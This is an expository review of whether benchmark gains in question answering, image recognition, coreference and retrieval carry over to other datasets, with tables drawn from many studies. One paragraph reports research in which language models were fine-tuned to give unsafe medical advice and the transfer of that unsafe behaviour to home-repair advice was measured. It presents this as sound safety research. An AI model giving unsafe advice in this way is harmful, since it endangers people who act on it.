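BERT improves on BiDAF by many more points on Amazon than on SQuAD. But BiDAF was only 22.8 points below the maximum score of 100 on SQuAD, compared with 43.8 on Amazon, and BERT closed a smaller share of that gap on Amazon. The slopes above 1 may therefore be an effect of the ceiling at 100, which limits how much good models' scores can differ on SQuAD more than it does on other datasets.

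The probit scale can correct for this by stretching the distances near 0 and 100. It replaces each score with the point that has that percentage of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. A score of 50 becomes 0, 84 becomes about 1 and 97.7 becomes about 2, so going from 84 to 97.7 counts as much as going from 50 to 84. A straight line also fits the Reddit and Amazon data better on this scale. The slopes are then 0.89 for the *New York Times*, 0.84 for Reddit and 0.95 for Amazon. All three are below 1, so the results don't show that progress on SQuAD produced even greater progress elsewhere.

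However, the slope on this scale for the new Wikipedia questions is 0.83, lower than any of those three. The gains shrink a little on new questions, but apparently no more on product reviews than on Wikipedia.

The wide range of models can make even a loose relationship look linear, which is another reason for caution. The next table covers only the ten best SQuAD leaderboard entries in the results and gives Kendall's tau between their rankings on SQuAD and on each new dataset.

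| New test set | Tau, top ten entries | Tau, without XLNet |
|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| *New York Times* | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Reddit | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Amazon | 0.69 | 0.83 |

At the top of the leaderboard, results agree much less closely than the lines suggest, and much of the disagreement comes from one entry, XLNet. It ranked first on SQuAD but 34th on the *New York Times* questions, where it lost 10.7 F1 points and about 40 points in exact match. This suggests that it often found the right passage but marked the wrong boundaries. XLNet-123, a variant, lost only 2.2 F1 points. Without XLNet, the top entries kept their order about as well on the other sources as on new Wikipedia questions.

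Even large leads can disappear, though. Smarnet, an older network, led Match-LSTM by 6.5 F1 on SQuAD. Its lead was 5.4 on new Wikipedia questions and 6.1 on *New York Times* articles, but it trailed by 1.4 on Reddit.

### The same pattern in larger comparisons

*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest to build question-answering systems that perform well on unfamiliar datasets. The organisers converted 18 datasets to SQuAD's format. Teams trained their systems on six, and the organisers ranked the systems by average F1 on the other twelve. Teams had sample questions from six of those twelve but didn't know what the remaining six were.

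Ten teams entered. The winner, Baidu's D-Net, averaged 72.5 F1 on the twelve unfamiliar datasets, 10.7 points above the organisers' BERT-Large baseline. On the six training datasets, it led the baseline by 7.8 points. The published results cover nine of the ten entries and two baselines. Among these eleven systems, those that scored higher on the training datasets almost always scored higher on the unfamiliar ones, and the same three systems ranked highest on both.

 

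Across the eleven systems, average scores on the datasets they were trained on and average scores on other datasets had a Pearson correlation of 0.99. Each extra point on the training datasets went with 1.3 extra points on the others, where the baseline had more room to improve. As a share of the baseline's remaining errors, D-Net removed about 33% on the training datasets and 28% on the others.

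The gain varied widely between datasets. The best system beat the baseline by 18 points on DROP, where the baseline scored only 43.5, and by 4 points on a set of simple template questions, where the baseline scored 84.9. Fisch and colleagues also trained the baseline further on a small sample of questions from each of six target datasets. It still did worse than D-Net, which had no such training, on five of the six.

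Training on several datasets also helped some contest entries on Miller's test sets. Apple's entry, Delphi, scored 94.7 on SQuAD, almost the same as SpanBERT, a leaderboard entry that scored 94.6. On Amazon reviews, Delphi scored 87.7 and SpanBERT scored 84.8. Other contest entries did about as well on the new test sets as ordinary SQuAD models with similar SQuAD scores, so more varied training data didn't reliably help.

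*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to 15 datasets besides SQuAD and more than 350 models, which had between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. Most of the models had been fine-tuned on SQuAD, meaning they were trained on general text and then trained further on SQuAD's questions. Awadalla and colleagues corrected for the ceiling with the logit scale, log(p / (1 − p)) for a score p between 0 and 1, which stretches the ends much as the probit scale does.

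On that scale, the fully fine-tuned models fell close to one line. Neither size nor architecture moved them far from it, and two training techniques meant to improve robustness made no noticeable difference. A new method's SQuAD score alone was usually enough to predict its average score on other datasets.

The exceptions were models that had seen few or no SQuAD examples. Some received only the question and paragraph, and others also received a few solved examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. For a given SQuAD score, these models did better on the other datasets than fine-tuned models did. The best fine-tuned model beat the best model prompted with examples by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. When Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of SQuAD questions used to fine-tune GPT-type models from 16 to 1,024,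 the models' SQuAD scores rose, but their advantage on the other datasets at a given SQuAD score shrank.

Some datasets also differed from the average over all 15. On SearchQA the line was flatter, so a gain on SQuAD came with a smaller gain there. On DROP, fine-tuned models improved quickly only once they had passed about 70 F1 on SQuAD. Awadalla and colleagues generally trained each model once. They also used SQuAD as the only home dataset, so their results can't show whether another home dataset would predict as well.

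A model that outperforms others may still not be good enough to use. *Comparative Analysis of 47 Context-Based Question Answer Models Across 8 Diverse Datasets* (Muneeb, 2025) tested ready-made models without further training and found that those trained on SQuAD did best. One of them answered 96% of the questions correctly on a biomedical dataset but 11% on QuAC, whose questions come from conversations.

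### When a better home score goes with a worse score elsewhere

Some gains on one dataset become losses on another. In an invented example, suppose a model can answer 70 of the 100 yes/no questions in each of two datasets and guesses the rest, for an expected score of 85 on both. From the first dataset, it then learns a clue that gives the right answer to 80% of the remaining 30 questions there, but to only 20% of them in the second. Its score rises to 94 on the first dataset and falls to 76 on the second.

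Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, proved that even in a simple linear model, higher accuracy on data like the training set can come with lower accuracy on other data. Their main real-world example was a set of medical images. They retrained the last layer of existing networks many times, varying the random starting point and the length of training. Often, the versions with slightly higher accuracy on images from the same source as the training data did worse on images from elsewhere. They found the same pattern to some extent in four of five other datasets, including one of research papers.

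They also pointed to reversals in published results for three language-inference benchmarks, where the outside test sets were built so that shortcuts would fail. In their own question-answering experiments, where the changes in the data were milder, the two scores rose together. This fits the SQuAD results. A SQuAD model isn't trained on product reviews, but most of what it has learned about finding answers still applies to them.

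Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies could easily have missed reversals, because researchers usually keep the version of each model with the best home score. Leaderboard teams also submit their best versions, so the straight lines through leaderboard entries can't show whether a version with a lower SQuAD score would have done better on Reddit. Teney and colleagues don't know how common reversals are, and their examples mostly compare versions of one method rather than different methods.

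Results on one outside dataset may not hold on another, either. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of language models on 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI and tested them on seven other inference datasets. The table shows results for the largest model in each family after training on SNLI. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | SNLI (home) | MNLI | SciTail | PAWS |
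|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 96.1 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 49.7 |
| OLMo2 32B | 98.0 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 69.6 |

OLMo2 leads by 1.9 points on the dataset used for training. It leads by 20 on PAWS, which tests whether sentences with similar words mean the same thing, but trails by 16 on SciTail, which uses school science questions. At each stage of each model's training, Boglioni and colleagues also took its scores on other datasets and subtracted the scores that its result on the training dataset would predict. They then checked whether the differences rose and fell together across datasets. For some pairs of datasets, the differences moved together in one model and in opposite directions in another. Some of this instability may come from the small training sets, as there were only 128 training examples and three runs per model.

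A new method can also show a small gain on the dataset it was trained on and a larger one on others. *LongBEL* (2026) introduced a method for matching medical terms in a text to entries in a database. It uses the whole document, while the baseline reads one sentence at a time. When both were trained and tested on the SPACCC dataset, the new method scored 65.3% and the baseline 65.1%. When the same trained models were tested on two other datasets, the new method led by 13 and 15 points. Across all six pairings of different training and test datasets, it led by 5.4 to 15.6 points, compared with 0.2 to 4.3 points when the training and test data came from the same dataset.

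How far training transfers can depend on which layers are trained, as well as on the home score. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied the transfer of bad behaviour instead of skill. They fine-tuned five language models to give unsafe medical advice, then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice about home repairs. On the probit scale, the results again fell near one line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along it. But training only the last three layers gave a slope of 0.37, compared with 0.63 for the first three. These results don't show whether the choice of layers has a similar effect on reading comprehension.

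### Moving a model and retraining a method

Scores in all these tests depend on both the method and its training data. Talmor and Berant also trained BERT and DocQA on each target dataset, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. The table shows BERT's lead over DocQA in exact match, first with both trained on SQuAD and then with both trained on the dataset in the first column.

| Tested on | BERT's lead, both trained on SQuAD | BERT's lead, both trained on the target |
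|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| NewsQA | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| TriviaQA with Wikipedia pages | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| TriviaQA with Google snippets | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| HotpotQA | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| SearchQA | −1.1 | 0.9 |

BERT does slightly worse than DocQA on SearchQA when both are trained on SQuAD, and slightly better when both are trained on SearchQA. When both are trained and tested on the same dataset, BERT leads on every dataset in the study, including the five smaller ones not shown here. But its lead on SQuAD is a poor guide to how large its lead is elsewhere. Replacing DocQA with BERT adds 10.0 points on SQuAD and almost as much on NewsQA, but less than a point on SearchQA, a difference small enough that another training run might change it.

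Talmor and Berant suggest that BERT helps most with text like the Wikipedia articles it was pretrained on. Results on the two versions of TriviaQA support this. The questions are the same, but BERT's lead is 8.5 points with Wikipedia pages and only 1.8 with Google snippets. SQuAD consists entirely of Wikipedia paragraphs, so it was a favourable dataset for measuring BERT's gains.

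## Whether methods keep their ranking when retrained on other datasets

Talmor and Berant found that BERT stayed ahead of DocQA, but they retrained only those two methods, too few to show whether a whole ranking holds. Liu and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 20 methods, and their study is the most direct evidence on whether SQuAD's ranking holds on other datasets.

In *Can Small and Synthetic Benchmarks Drive Modeling Innovation?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) asked whether a smaller or more artificial benchmark could have led researchers to the same inventions as SQuAD did. In the 2023 version, Liu and colleagues changed the title and asked more generally whether gains hold across benchmarks.

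### Concurrence

In their definitions, a benchmark B is a pair of datasets, one for training and one for testing. A method a takes the training set and produces a trained model, and EVAL(a, B) is that model's score on B's own test set, in this case exact match. The *concurrence* of two benchmarks is the correlation between the methods' scores on them:

CONCUR(B₁, B₂; A, EVAL) = CORR(P₁, P₂)

A is the set of methods, and P₁ and P₂ are their scores on the first and second benchmarks. CORR can be Pearson's *r* or Kendall's tau. As a rough guide, Liu and colleagues say that benchmarks with high concurrence often have a tau above 0.80.

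Every model is tested on the same kind of data it was trained on, so distribution shift does not affect the results. The figure depends on which methods researchers compare, so the set of methods is part of its definition.

Twenty methods make 190 pairs, and the number of pairs that change order follows from tau:

D = 95 × (1 − τ)

A tau of 0.94 means that about 6 pairs swap places, and a tau of 0.77 means that 22 do.

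### Twenty methods on SQuAD and five similar benchmarks

Ten of the methods are networks from 2016 to 2018 that were trained on question answering from scratch, except for their pretrained word vectors. They are RaSoR, BiDAF, BiDAF++, QANet, and two versions each of DocumentReader, Mnemonic Reader and FusionNet, one with extra linguistic information and one without. The other ten are versions of BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and SpanBERT, all pretrained on ordinary text.

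Liu and colleagues trained each of the 20 methods on each of 32 benchmarks with six sets of hyperparameters, the one used for SQuAD and five drawn at random, for a total of 3,840 experiments. Their own SQuAD scores, on the development set, were within about two points of the published ones.

Like SQuAD, five of the benchmarks have human-written questions. Four appeared in earlier sections. The fifth, QAMR, has questions about single sentences, which Liu and colleagues joined back into passages. The table gives each benchmark's agreement with SQuAD, and the last column shows the largest lead on SQuAD that became a deficit on the other benchmark.

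| Benchmark | Tau, all 20 methods | Swapped pairs, of 190 | Tau, ten older networks | Tau, ten pretrained methods | Largest lead reversed, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAMR | 0.94 | 6 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 3.2 |
| HotpotQA | 0.92 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| NewsQA | 0.87 | 12 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 2.8 |
| Natural Questions | 0.84 | 15 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 8.0 |
| DROP | 0.77 | 22 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 12.3 |

Only DROP falls below 0.80. The lowest agreement between any two of the six benchmarks is 0.69, for Natural Questions and DROP, which rank 29 pairs of methods in opposite orders.

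These figures are high, but much of the agreement comes from the gap between pretrained methods and older ones. In 100 of the 190 pairs, one method is pretrained and the other isn't. On SQuAD the worst pretrained method beats the best older network by more than eight points, and on every other benchmark in the table except DROP, all ten pretrained methods also beat all ten older ones. If a benchmark preserved this gap but ordered the methods within each generation at random, half of the other 90 pairs would swap on average, and tau would be (145 − 45)/190, or about 0.53. So the natural baseline for this set of methods is 0.53 rather than zero.

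The ranking of the older networks is less stable. FusionNet leads RaSoR by 8.0 points on SQuAD, but on Natural Questions it scores 59.6 and RaSoR 60.0. Between Natural Questions and DROP, the older networks' tau is only 0.16, not much above the 0 expected from random orderings.

Some of this could be noise. The ten older networks are spread over 8.2 points on SQuAD but only 3.4 on Natural Questions, so small accidents of training could change their order there. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023), which applies concurrence to another kind of task, proposes measuring this noise by comparing a benchmark with itself, using models trained with different random seeds. It treats the resulting "self-concurrence" as an upper bound on agreement with any other benchmark. Liu and colleagues' tables give only one score per method and benchmark, so they don't show how close 0.42 is to that bound.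 Noise also can't be the whole explanation, because the narrow spread on Natural Questions across two years of new architectures means that most of those SQuAD gains were smaller there.

On DROP, eight of the 22 swaps involve one method, the smaller version of BERT. It beats every older network by 8 to 17 points on SQuAD but scores below eight of them on DROP. Liu and colleagues point out that DROP's questions were collected using BiDAF as an adversary. This may explain why DROP is unusual, but it doesn't explain why BERT scores below older networks, since questions chosen to defeat BiDAF should have been harder for BiDAF's close relatives than for BERT.

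### How large the gains were on each benchmark

A correlation gives little information about how many points a new method gains. The next table splits the progress from BiDAF to ALBERT's largest version, the best of the 20 methods on SQuAD, into three steps. For each step, it gives the gain in exact match when the methods are trained and tested on the named benchmark.

| Step | SQuAD | QAMR | HotpotQA | NewsQA | Natural Questions | DROP |
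|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF to FusionNet | 5.5 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 6.5 |
| FusionNet to BERT (base) | 8.6 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.5 | −5.2 |
| BERT (base) to ALBERT (xxlarge) | 7.6 | 9.8 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 5.8 | 26.0 |
| All three steps | 21.7 | 22.3 | 17.2 | 17.7 | 14.5 | 27.3 |

Over the whole period, the gain in points on each of these benchmarks was at least two-thirds of the gain on SQuAD, and on two of them it was larger. The gains from one method to the next were far less consistent. The smaller BERT scored much higher than FusionNet on SQuAD and Natural Questions, slightly higher on HotpotQA and lower on DROP. In 2018, their SQuAD scores would have been of rather little help to someone choosing between the two methods for a new collection of documents.

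### Smaller training sets and missing words

Liu and colleagues also tested how far they could depart from SQuAD before the ranking changed, first by cutting down its training set. Tau with the full benchmark was 0.96 at 40,000 or 60,000 questions, 0.94 at 20,000, 0.87 at 10,000 and 0.77 at 1,000.

The ranking changes because some methods need more data than others. With 10,000 training questions, QANet scored 48.2, the lowest of the 20 methods, and RaSoR scored 49.4. With the full training set, QANet led RaSoR by 7.6 points. A method that needs more data can therefore rank low on a small benchmark even if it would do well on a larger one. Even so, training on a quarter of SQuAD's data gives nearly the same ranking as training on all of it.

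They also compared SQuAD with cloze benchmarks, which have fill-in-the-blank questions. These are easy to make because a program can delete words from existing text. In the Children's Book Test, the model reads part of a story and must find the word missing from a later sentence. In LAMBADA, the missing word is the last one of a passage. Tau with SQuAD is 0.85 for common nouns in the Children's Book Test, 0.88 for names in the same test, and 0.85 for LAMBADA.

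The Children's Book Test existed before SQuAD, so Liu and colleagues raise the possibility that nobody needed SQuAD. They caution that a benchmark that would have led researchers to the same inventions must rank them in the same order as SQuAD does, but that this is not enough. What people invent also depends on the other benchmarks and ideas around at the time, and no experiment can recreate those conditions.

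### A method fitted to SQuAD

DocumentReader's SQuAD results were a misleading guide to how it would rank on one cloze benchmark built from CNN news stories. On SQuAD it scores 69.7, which is 2.3 points above BiDAF and 4.8 above RaSoR. On the CNN benchmark it scores 72.7, which is 2.9 points below BiDAF and 1.9 below RaSoR. BiDAF++ is level with DocumentReader on SQuAD but beats it by 6.5 points on the CNN benchmark.

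Liu and colleagues suspect the cause is how DocumentReader prepares its text. The original program, developed for SQuAD, looks up each word in GloVe, a large collection of ready-made word vectors, and replaces any word it doesn't find with a general symbol for unknown words. This does no harm on SQuAD, where nearly every word has a vector. But in the CNN benchmark, numbered labels replace the names of people and places so that models can't answer from general knowledge, and many of these labels are not in GloVe. DocumentReader turned all the missing labels into the same symbol, so it couldn't tell the possible answers apart and did no better than a program that always gives the most common answer.

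Its score of 72.7 came after Liu and colleagues fixed this fault by keeping the labels distinct. Because it still trailed, they think the assumption about vocabulary may also have influenced the network's design. That is a guess, but the fault is well documented and is a good example of how a method can fit one dataset through its developers' assumptions, which retraining doesn't change.

Overall tau between SQuAD and the CNN benchmark is still about 0.81. A badly misplaced method can hide inside a correlation that looks high.

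ReCoRD, another set of fill-in-the-blank questions about news, ranks the ten older networks differently from SQuAD for a different reason. Its makers removed every question that SAN, a strong model from before BERT, answered correctly. SAN's published SQuAD score of 76.2 is higher than any of the ten networks' scores, so the remaining questions were ones that a better model had already failed. None of the ten reached 40 on ReCoRD, and five scored below 32.5, the score a program gets by always naming the most common entity. Tau between the SQuAD and ReCoRD rankings is 0.29 for these networks, compared with 0.82 for the pretrained methods, all of which do better than SAN on SQuAD. Any benchmark filtered with a model can have the same problem, separating methods stronger than the filter but giving little information about weaker ones.

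### Artificial questions

Earlier synthetic benchmarks did badly. The best known, bAbI, consists of short generated stories about people moving between rooms or handing each other objects. Each story is designed to test one skill. In the simplest task, a model might read where John and Mary went and then have to answer where Mary is.

With 900 training examples, 18 of the 20 methods got every question in that task right. On the harder tasks, methods often scored either perfectly or poorly. In one task, which involved inferring an animal's colour from other animals of its kind, eight methods scored 100% with 9,000 training examples and the other twelve scored between 44% and 57%. A benchmark like this can't reproduce a ranking in which methods improved a point or two at a time.

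Liu and colleagues then built two synthetic benchmarks of their own. The first, FuzzySyntheticQA, tests only approximate word matching. Its passages are gibberish. To make one, a program:

1. Draws 150 words at random from a vocabulary of about 68,000.
2. Picks one of them as the answer.
3. Copies up to ten words from around the answer and leaves a blank in its place.
4. Replaces some of the copied words with related ones, moves words by up to three positions and drops about a fifth of them.

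In one example, the answer is "chop". The passage has "Pilgrims" just before it and "draftsmanship 203" soon after it. The question has "Pigs" before the blank and "286 airmanship" after it. To find the answer, a model has to match the words around the blank to the similar words around "chop".

Among the older networks, tau between this benchmark and SQuAD is 0.78, the same as for QAMR and higher than for the other four human-written benchmarks. Much of the difference between these networks' SQuAD scores apparently came from how well they matched similar words, which fits what Weissenborn and colleagues found with FastQA. Ordinary benchmarks may therefore agree partly because the same shortcut works on all of them.

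The order of the pretrained methods on FuzzySyntheticQA, however, is closer to the reverse of their order on SQuAD (tau is −0.24), and most older networks beat most pretrained ones. When Liu and colleagues replaced the gibberish passages with Wikipedia passages, tau over all methods was still negative (−0.19), so the gibberish was not the only cause.

Some of the pretrained methods' scores seem to come from failed training runs. Four of these methods, including the large versions of RoBERTa and SpanBERT, got less than 1% right. On another variant, with passages written by the language model GPT-2, SpanBERT's large version scored 71.6 and its base version 9.3. Because the reversed ranking includes such results, it is poor evidence that pretraining makes a method worse at word matching.

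The second benchmark, WikidataSyntheticQA, is also far from natural language but requires more than matching. A program writes out 50 facts from Wikidata, an online database, one after another. One fact might be that the astronaut Mae Jemison worked for NASA. The program chooses at random among the names Wikidata lists for each item, so Jemison's birthplace, Decatur, can appear as "The River City". It then makes a question by leaving out part of a fact. It may also reverse the relation ("employee" for "employer") or replace the remaining item with a broader term, such as "space agency" for NASA.

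With 10,000 training questions of this kind, tau with SQuAD is 0.86 over all 20 methods, higher than for Natural Questions. The alternative names are essential, because without them nearly every method scored almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues think pretraining helps here because pretrained methods have already learned some relations between words, such as that NASA is a space agency. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

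### How broadly the gains hold

The results for overall progress from 2016 to 2020 support Liu and colleagues' view that gains hold broadly. They support it less for leads of two or three points, because leads of that size reversed on all five human-written benchmarks.

The choice of methods probably raised the agreement. All 20 come from published work that did well enough for others to reuse it. An idea that helped only on SQuAD was less likely to be reused, and so less likely to be included in the study. Liu and colleagues also note that researchers often tested the older networks only on SQuAD, but usually tested pretrained methods on many benchmarks. The pretrained methods were therefore already known to do well on more than one dataset. This may partly explain why their ranking is more stable on all five benchmarks, even though both groups cover a similar range of SQuAD scores. Their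 ranking is also more stable because several of them are small and large versions of the same method, and the large version nearly always scores higher.

Some of the 20 entries are also closely related. They come from seven older networks and five pretrained families, and two versions of FusionNet tend to do well or badly on the same datasets.

The hyperparameter search was small and could have shifted the result in either direction. Liu and colleagues tried six settings for each method, the one that worked on SQuAD and five random alternatives. This favors methods whose SQuAD settings happen to suit other data over methods that need careful tuning for each dataset. They acknowledge this and say that tuning every method for every benchmark would have taken too many resources.

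All 32 benchmarks also share one format, in which the model gets a passage and must select the answer from it. Liu and colleagues left out the bAbI tasks that call for a "yes" or "no" and removed the answer options from benchmarks that offered them. The shared format makes the benchmarks easier to compare, but the study covers only different questions within one task, not other language tasks.

### Rankings carry over, scores do not

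In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) discusses the many complaints against benchmarks, including that researchers overfit to them and that models exploit artefacts in the data. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), Hardt also uses the term "iron rule" of machine learning for judging a new algorithm by whether it beats the best existing score.

In an article about the book for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts the complaints but argues that they don't explain why benchmarks have worked. He says scores don't carry over even between similar datasets, but the ranking of models does "to a surprising degree", and the ranking is what researchers need from a benchmark. Liu and colleagues' results look much like this. ALBERT's largest version scores 89 on SQuAD and 61 on NewsQA, but it is the best of the 20 models on both.

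Most of Hardt's evidence comes from image recognition. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as they could make it, with 1,000 categories and 1,000 images in each. They chose categories that ImageNet lacks, such as "cleats" and "batter", and picked images from a huge web crawl by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions. Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known architectures from scratch, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022).

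The nine networks ranked in the same order on the new dataset as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on the new dataset, so the best network had about one and a half times AlexNet's accuracy on both. The correlation between the networks' relative gains over AlexNet on the two datasets was 0.99.

Salaudeen and Hardt knew which ranking to expect, so they could have kept tuning a network until it took its expected place. To prevent this, they fixed the number of tuning runs in advance and widened the search only when a network failed to train at all. The result is impressive, but nine famous architectures from ten years of rapid progress are easy to rank. Even so, Salaudeen and Hardt warn that some of them perform so similarly that chance in training could affect the comparison.

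Two earlier studies of image classifiers found similar results. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new test set for existing ImageNet models, much like Miller and colleagues' new Wikipedia questions. On one version of it, each of the 13 best models kept its rank or moved by one place. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) adapted 16 ImageNet-trained networks to 12 other image datasets. Accuracy on ImageNet correlated with accuracy after adaptation at 0.96 when they retrained the whole network, and at 0.99 when they used it as a fixed source of features.

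But the figure of 0.99 depended on how the networks were trained. Several common kinds of regularisation, techniques to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely, raised ImageNet accuracy slightly but made the features much worse for other datasets. A gain in the ImageNet ranking from one of these techniques would therefore have been specific to ImageNet.

### Objections from practical datasets and untested designs

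Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) noticed in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* that all 12 of those datasets, like ImageNet, consisted of images from the web. They chose six others whose makers had collected the images for a practical purpose, such as monitoring wildlife or screening for eye disease. They adapted 19 networks to each dataset, with extensive tuning.

A trend often seemed clear across all 19 networks because some were very old, but it mostly disappeared among those scoring above 70% on ImageNet. The table shows how much each measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed with ten extra points on ImageNet.

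| Dataset | Gain per ten points on ImageNet | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Human protein images | 2.9 | 0.26 |
| Wildlife camera traps | 1.1 | 0.17 |
| Melanoma | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Satellite images | 0.0 | 0.05 |

A dataset may also be too easy to separate good networks, so that those with higher ImageNet accuracy do no better on it. Fang and colleagues checked this against a public contest on the eye-disease data. The winning entry scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with clinicians, so there was room to improve. ResNet-50 reached 0.896 with more training data, larger images and more varied distortions of them. With the same changes, ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same design, reached 0.890, so the better ImageNet architecture didn't help.

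ImageNot doesn't answer this objection because its pictures also come from the web, though its categories and labels are very different from ImageNet's. Salaudeen and Hardt themselves point out that, in work by Kornblith's group, rankings carried over less well to some small, older datasets when networks were trained from scratch.

In *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) sampled 500 architectures from a broad family of possible designs, instead of selecting successful methods, and trained them on ImageNet and eight other datasets. Performance depended heavily on the dataset, and on some of the eight, designs that made fewer errors on ImageNet tended to make more errors. The correlations between errors on ImageNet and on the other datasets rose considerably when they replaced ImageNet with subsets of it that had fewer categories,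 which suggests that the number of categories affects which design is best.

 

These results show that rankings don't always carry over. They can still be compatible with ImageNot, because the two studies ranked different things. Salaudeen and Hardt chose nine architectures that had become popular, while Tuggener and colleagues took designs that nobody had selected. A popular design has usually worked for many people on many kinds of images, so its good ranking elsewhere is partly a result of that selection. Liu and colleagues' 20 question-answering methods were also established, so their results are a good guide to established methods but a weaker one to a new idea that someone has tried only on SQuAD.

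Studies of this kind can also compare only methods that exist. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that the choice of tasks can lead researchers to overemphasise some types of model and hold back others. If SQuAD discouraged work on a method that would have done better on other data, that method is missing from every ranking, so correlations between rankings can't show the loss.

Hardt extends the thesis to current language models only with conditions. Developers train these models on different data, so one may rank higher only because its training data included more material like the test. Many rankings also combine many tasks, and adding a few weak models to such a benchmark can change the order of the top models.

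## How gains carried over in other language tasks

Liu and colleagues studied only question answering, and results in other language tasks are more uneven. Programs that find names in the news improved even more on articles from 2020 than on the 1996 articles in their benchmark. But programs that work out which words refer to the same person lost most of a ten-point lead over an older system when researchers tested them on text from Wikipedia.

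### Leads over systems that learn nothing from the benchmark

Coreference resolution means deciding which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. In "Maria sold her car because she needed money", the words "Maria", "her" and "she" all refer to one person. The usual benchmark in the mid-2010s came from contests at the CoNLL conference, and is separate from the CoNLL-2003 dataset of names. Moosavi and Strube (2017), in *Lexical Features in Coreference Resolution*, compared three systems trained on this benchmark with an older Stanford system that follows hand-written rules, both on the benchmark and on WikiCoref, a set of Wikipedia articles whose annotators followed the benchmark's guidelines. The scores are averages of three kinds of F1.

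| System | CoNLL | Lead over rules | WikiCoref | Lead over rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 55.6 | | 51.8 | |
| Berkeley | 61.2 | 5.6 | 51.0 | −0.8 |
| Cort | 63.4 | 7.8 | 49.9 | −1.8 |
| Deep-coref | 65.6 | 10.0 | 53.1 | 1.4 |

Moosavi and Strube blame the systems' reliance on particular words. Depending on the type of text, between 38% and 77% of the coreferring names and descriptions in the test set also appear in the data used to build the systems. The overlap is highest for the Bible, so they removed the Bible from the training and development data and tested the systems on it again. Deep-coref's score fell from 75.6 to 66.1, and its lead over the rule-based system shrank from 10.6 points to about one. On weblogs, where the overlap is only 39%, the same procedure reduced the lead from 7.7 points to 3.4.

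The overlap alone doesn't prove memorisation, because many of the links that the rule-based system makes also appear in the training data, which that system never used. Removing the Bible from the training data is a better test, although it removes the Bible's style as well as its names.

Search engines show a similar pattern. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. Neural retrievers learn from examples which documents suit which queries, so they can also match a query to a document that uses different words. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) tested such retrievers on 18 datasets, including biomedical questions, tweets, arguments and fact checking. The table covers six retrievers trained on MS MARCO's search queries. The MS MARCO score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents are near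 the top of the first ten results.

| Method | How it ranks documents | MS MARCO | Average change from BM25 on the 18 datasets | Datasets where it beats BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Shared words | 22.8 | | |
| DeepCT | Shared words, with weights from BERT | 29.6 | −27.9% | 0 |
| SPARTA | Learned matches between words | 35.1 | −20.3% | 2 |
| ANCE | One vector per text | 38.8 | −7.4% | 4 |
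| TAS-B | One vector per text, trained differently | 40.8 | −2.8% | 8 |
| ColBERT | One vector per word | 40.1 | +2.5% | 9 |
| BM25 with re-ranker | A network reads the query with each of BM25's top 100 documents | 41.3 | +11% | 16 |

Thakur and colleagues conclude that performance on the training domain is not a good indicator of performance elsewhere. BM25 fits that conclusion, since it comes last on MS MARCO but beats four of the six neural methods on average elsewhere. But the neural methods in the table keep the same order relative to each other, except that TAS-B and ColBERT change places. A seventh, docT5query, is an exception. It uses a neural network to add likely queries to each document and then runs BM25, and it would rank sixth of the seven on MS MARCO and third elsewhere.

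Neither BM25 nor the coreference rules learned from the benchmark's training data. When a trained system beats such a baseline, its lead reflects both any improvement in method and the advantage of having seen similar examples. That advantage shrinks on other data, which can narrow the lead. When both systems were trained on the benchmark, the advantage shrinks for both, so their order is more likely to hold.

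Part of the neural retrievers' apparent failure also came from the test data. Nobody can judge every document for every query, so benchmark makers usually have people judge only the documents that existing search systems find, and count the rest as irrelevant. If those systems match words, a neural retriever gets no credit for a good document that they missed. On TREC-COVID, a collection of coronavirus research, nobody had judged 14.4% of ANCE's top ten results, compared with 6.4% of BM25's. When Thakur and colleagues judged these documents, ANCE's score rose from 65.4 to 73.5 and BM25's only from 65.6 to 66.8. TAS-B also improved, from 48.1 to 55.5, but still trailed BM25. One reason may be that TAS-B tends to rank very short documents highly. Half of its top results on this dataset had ten words or fewer.

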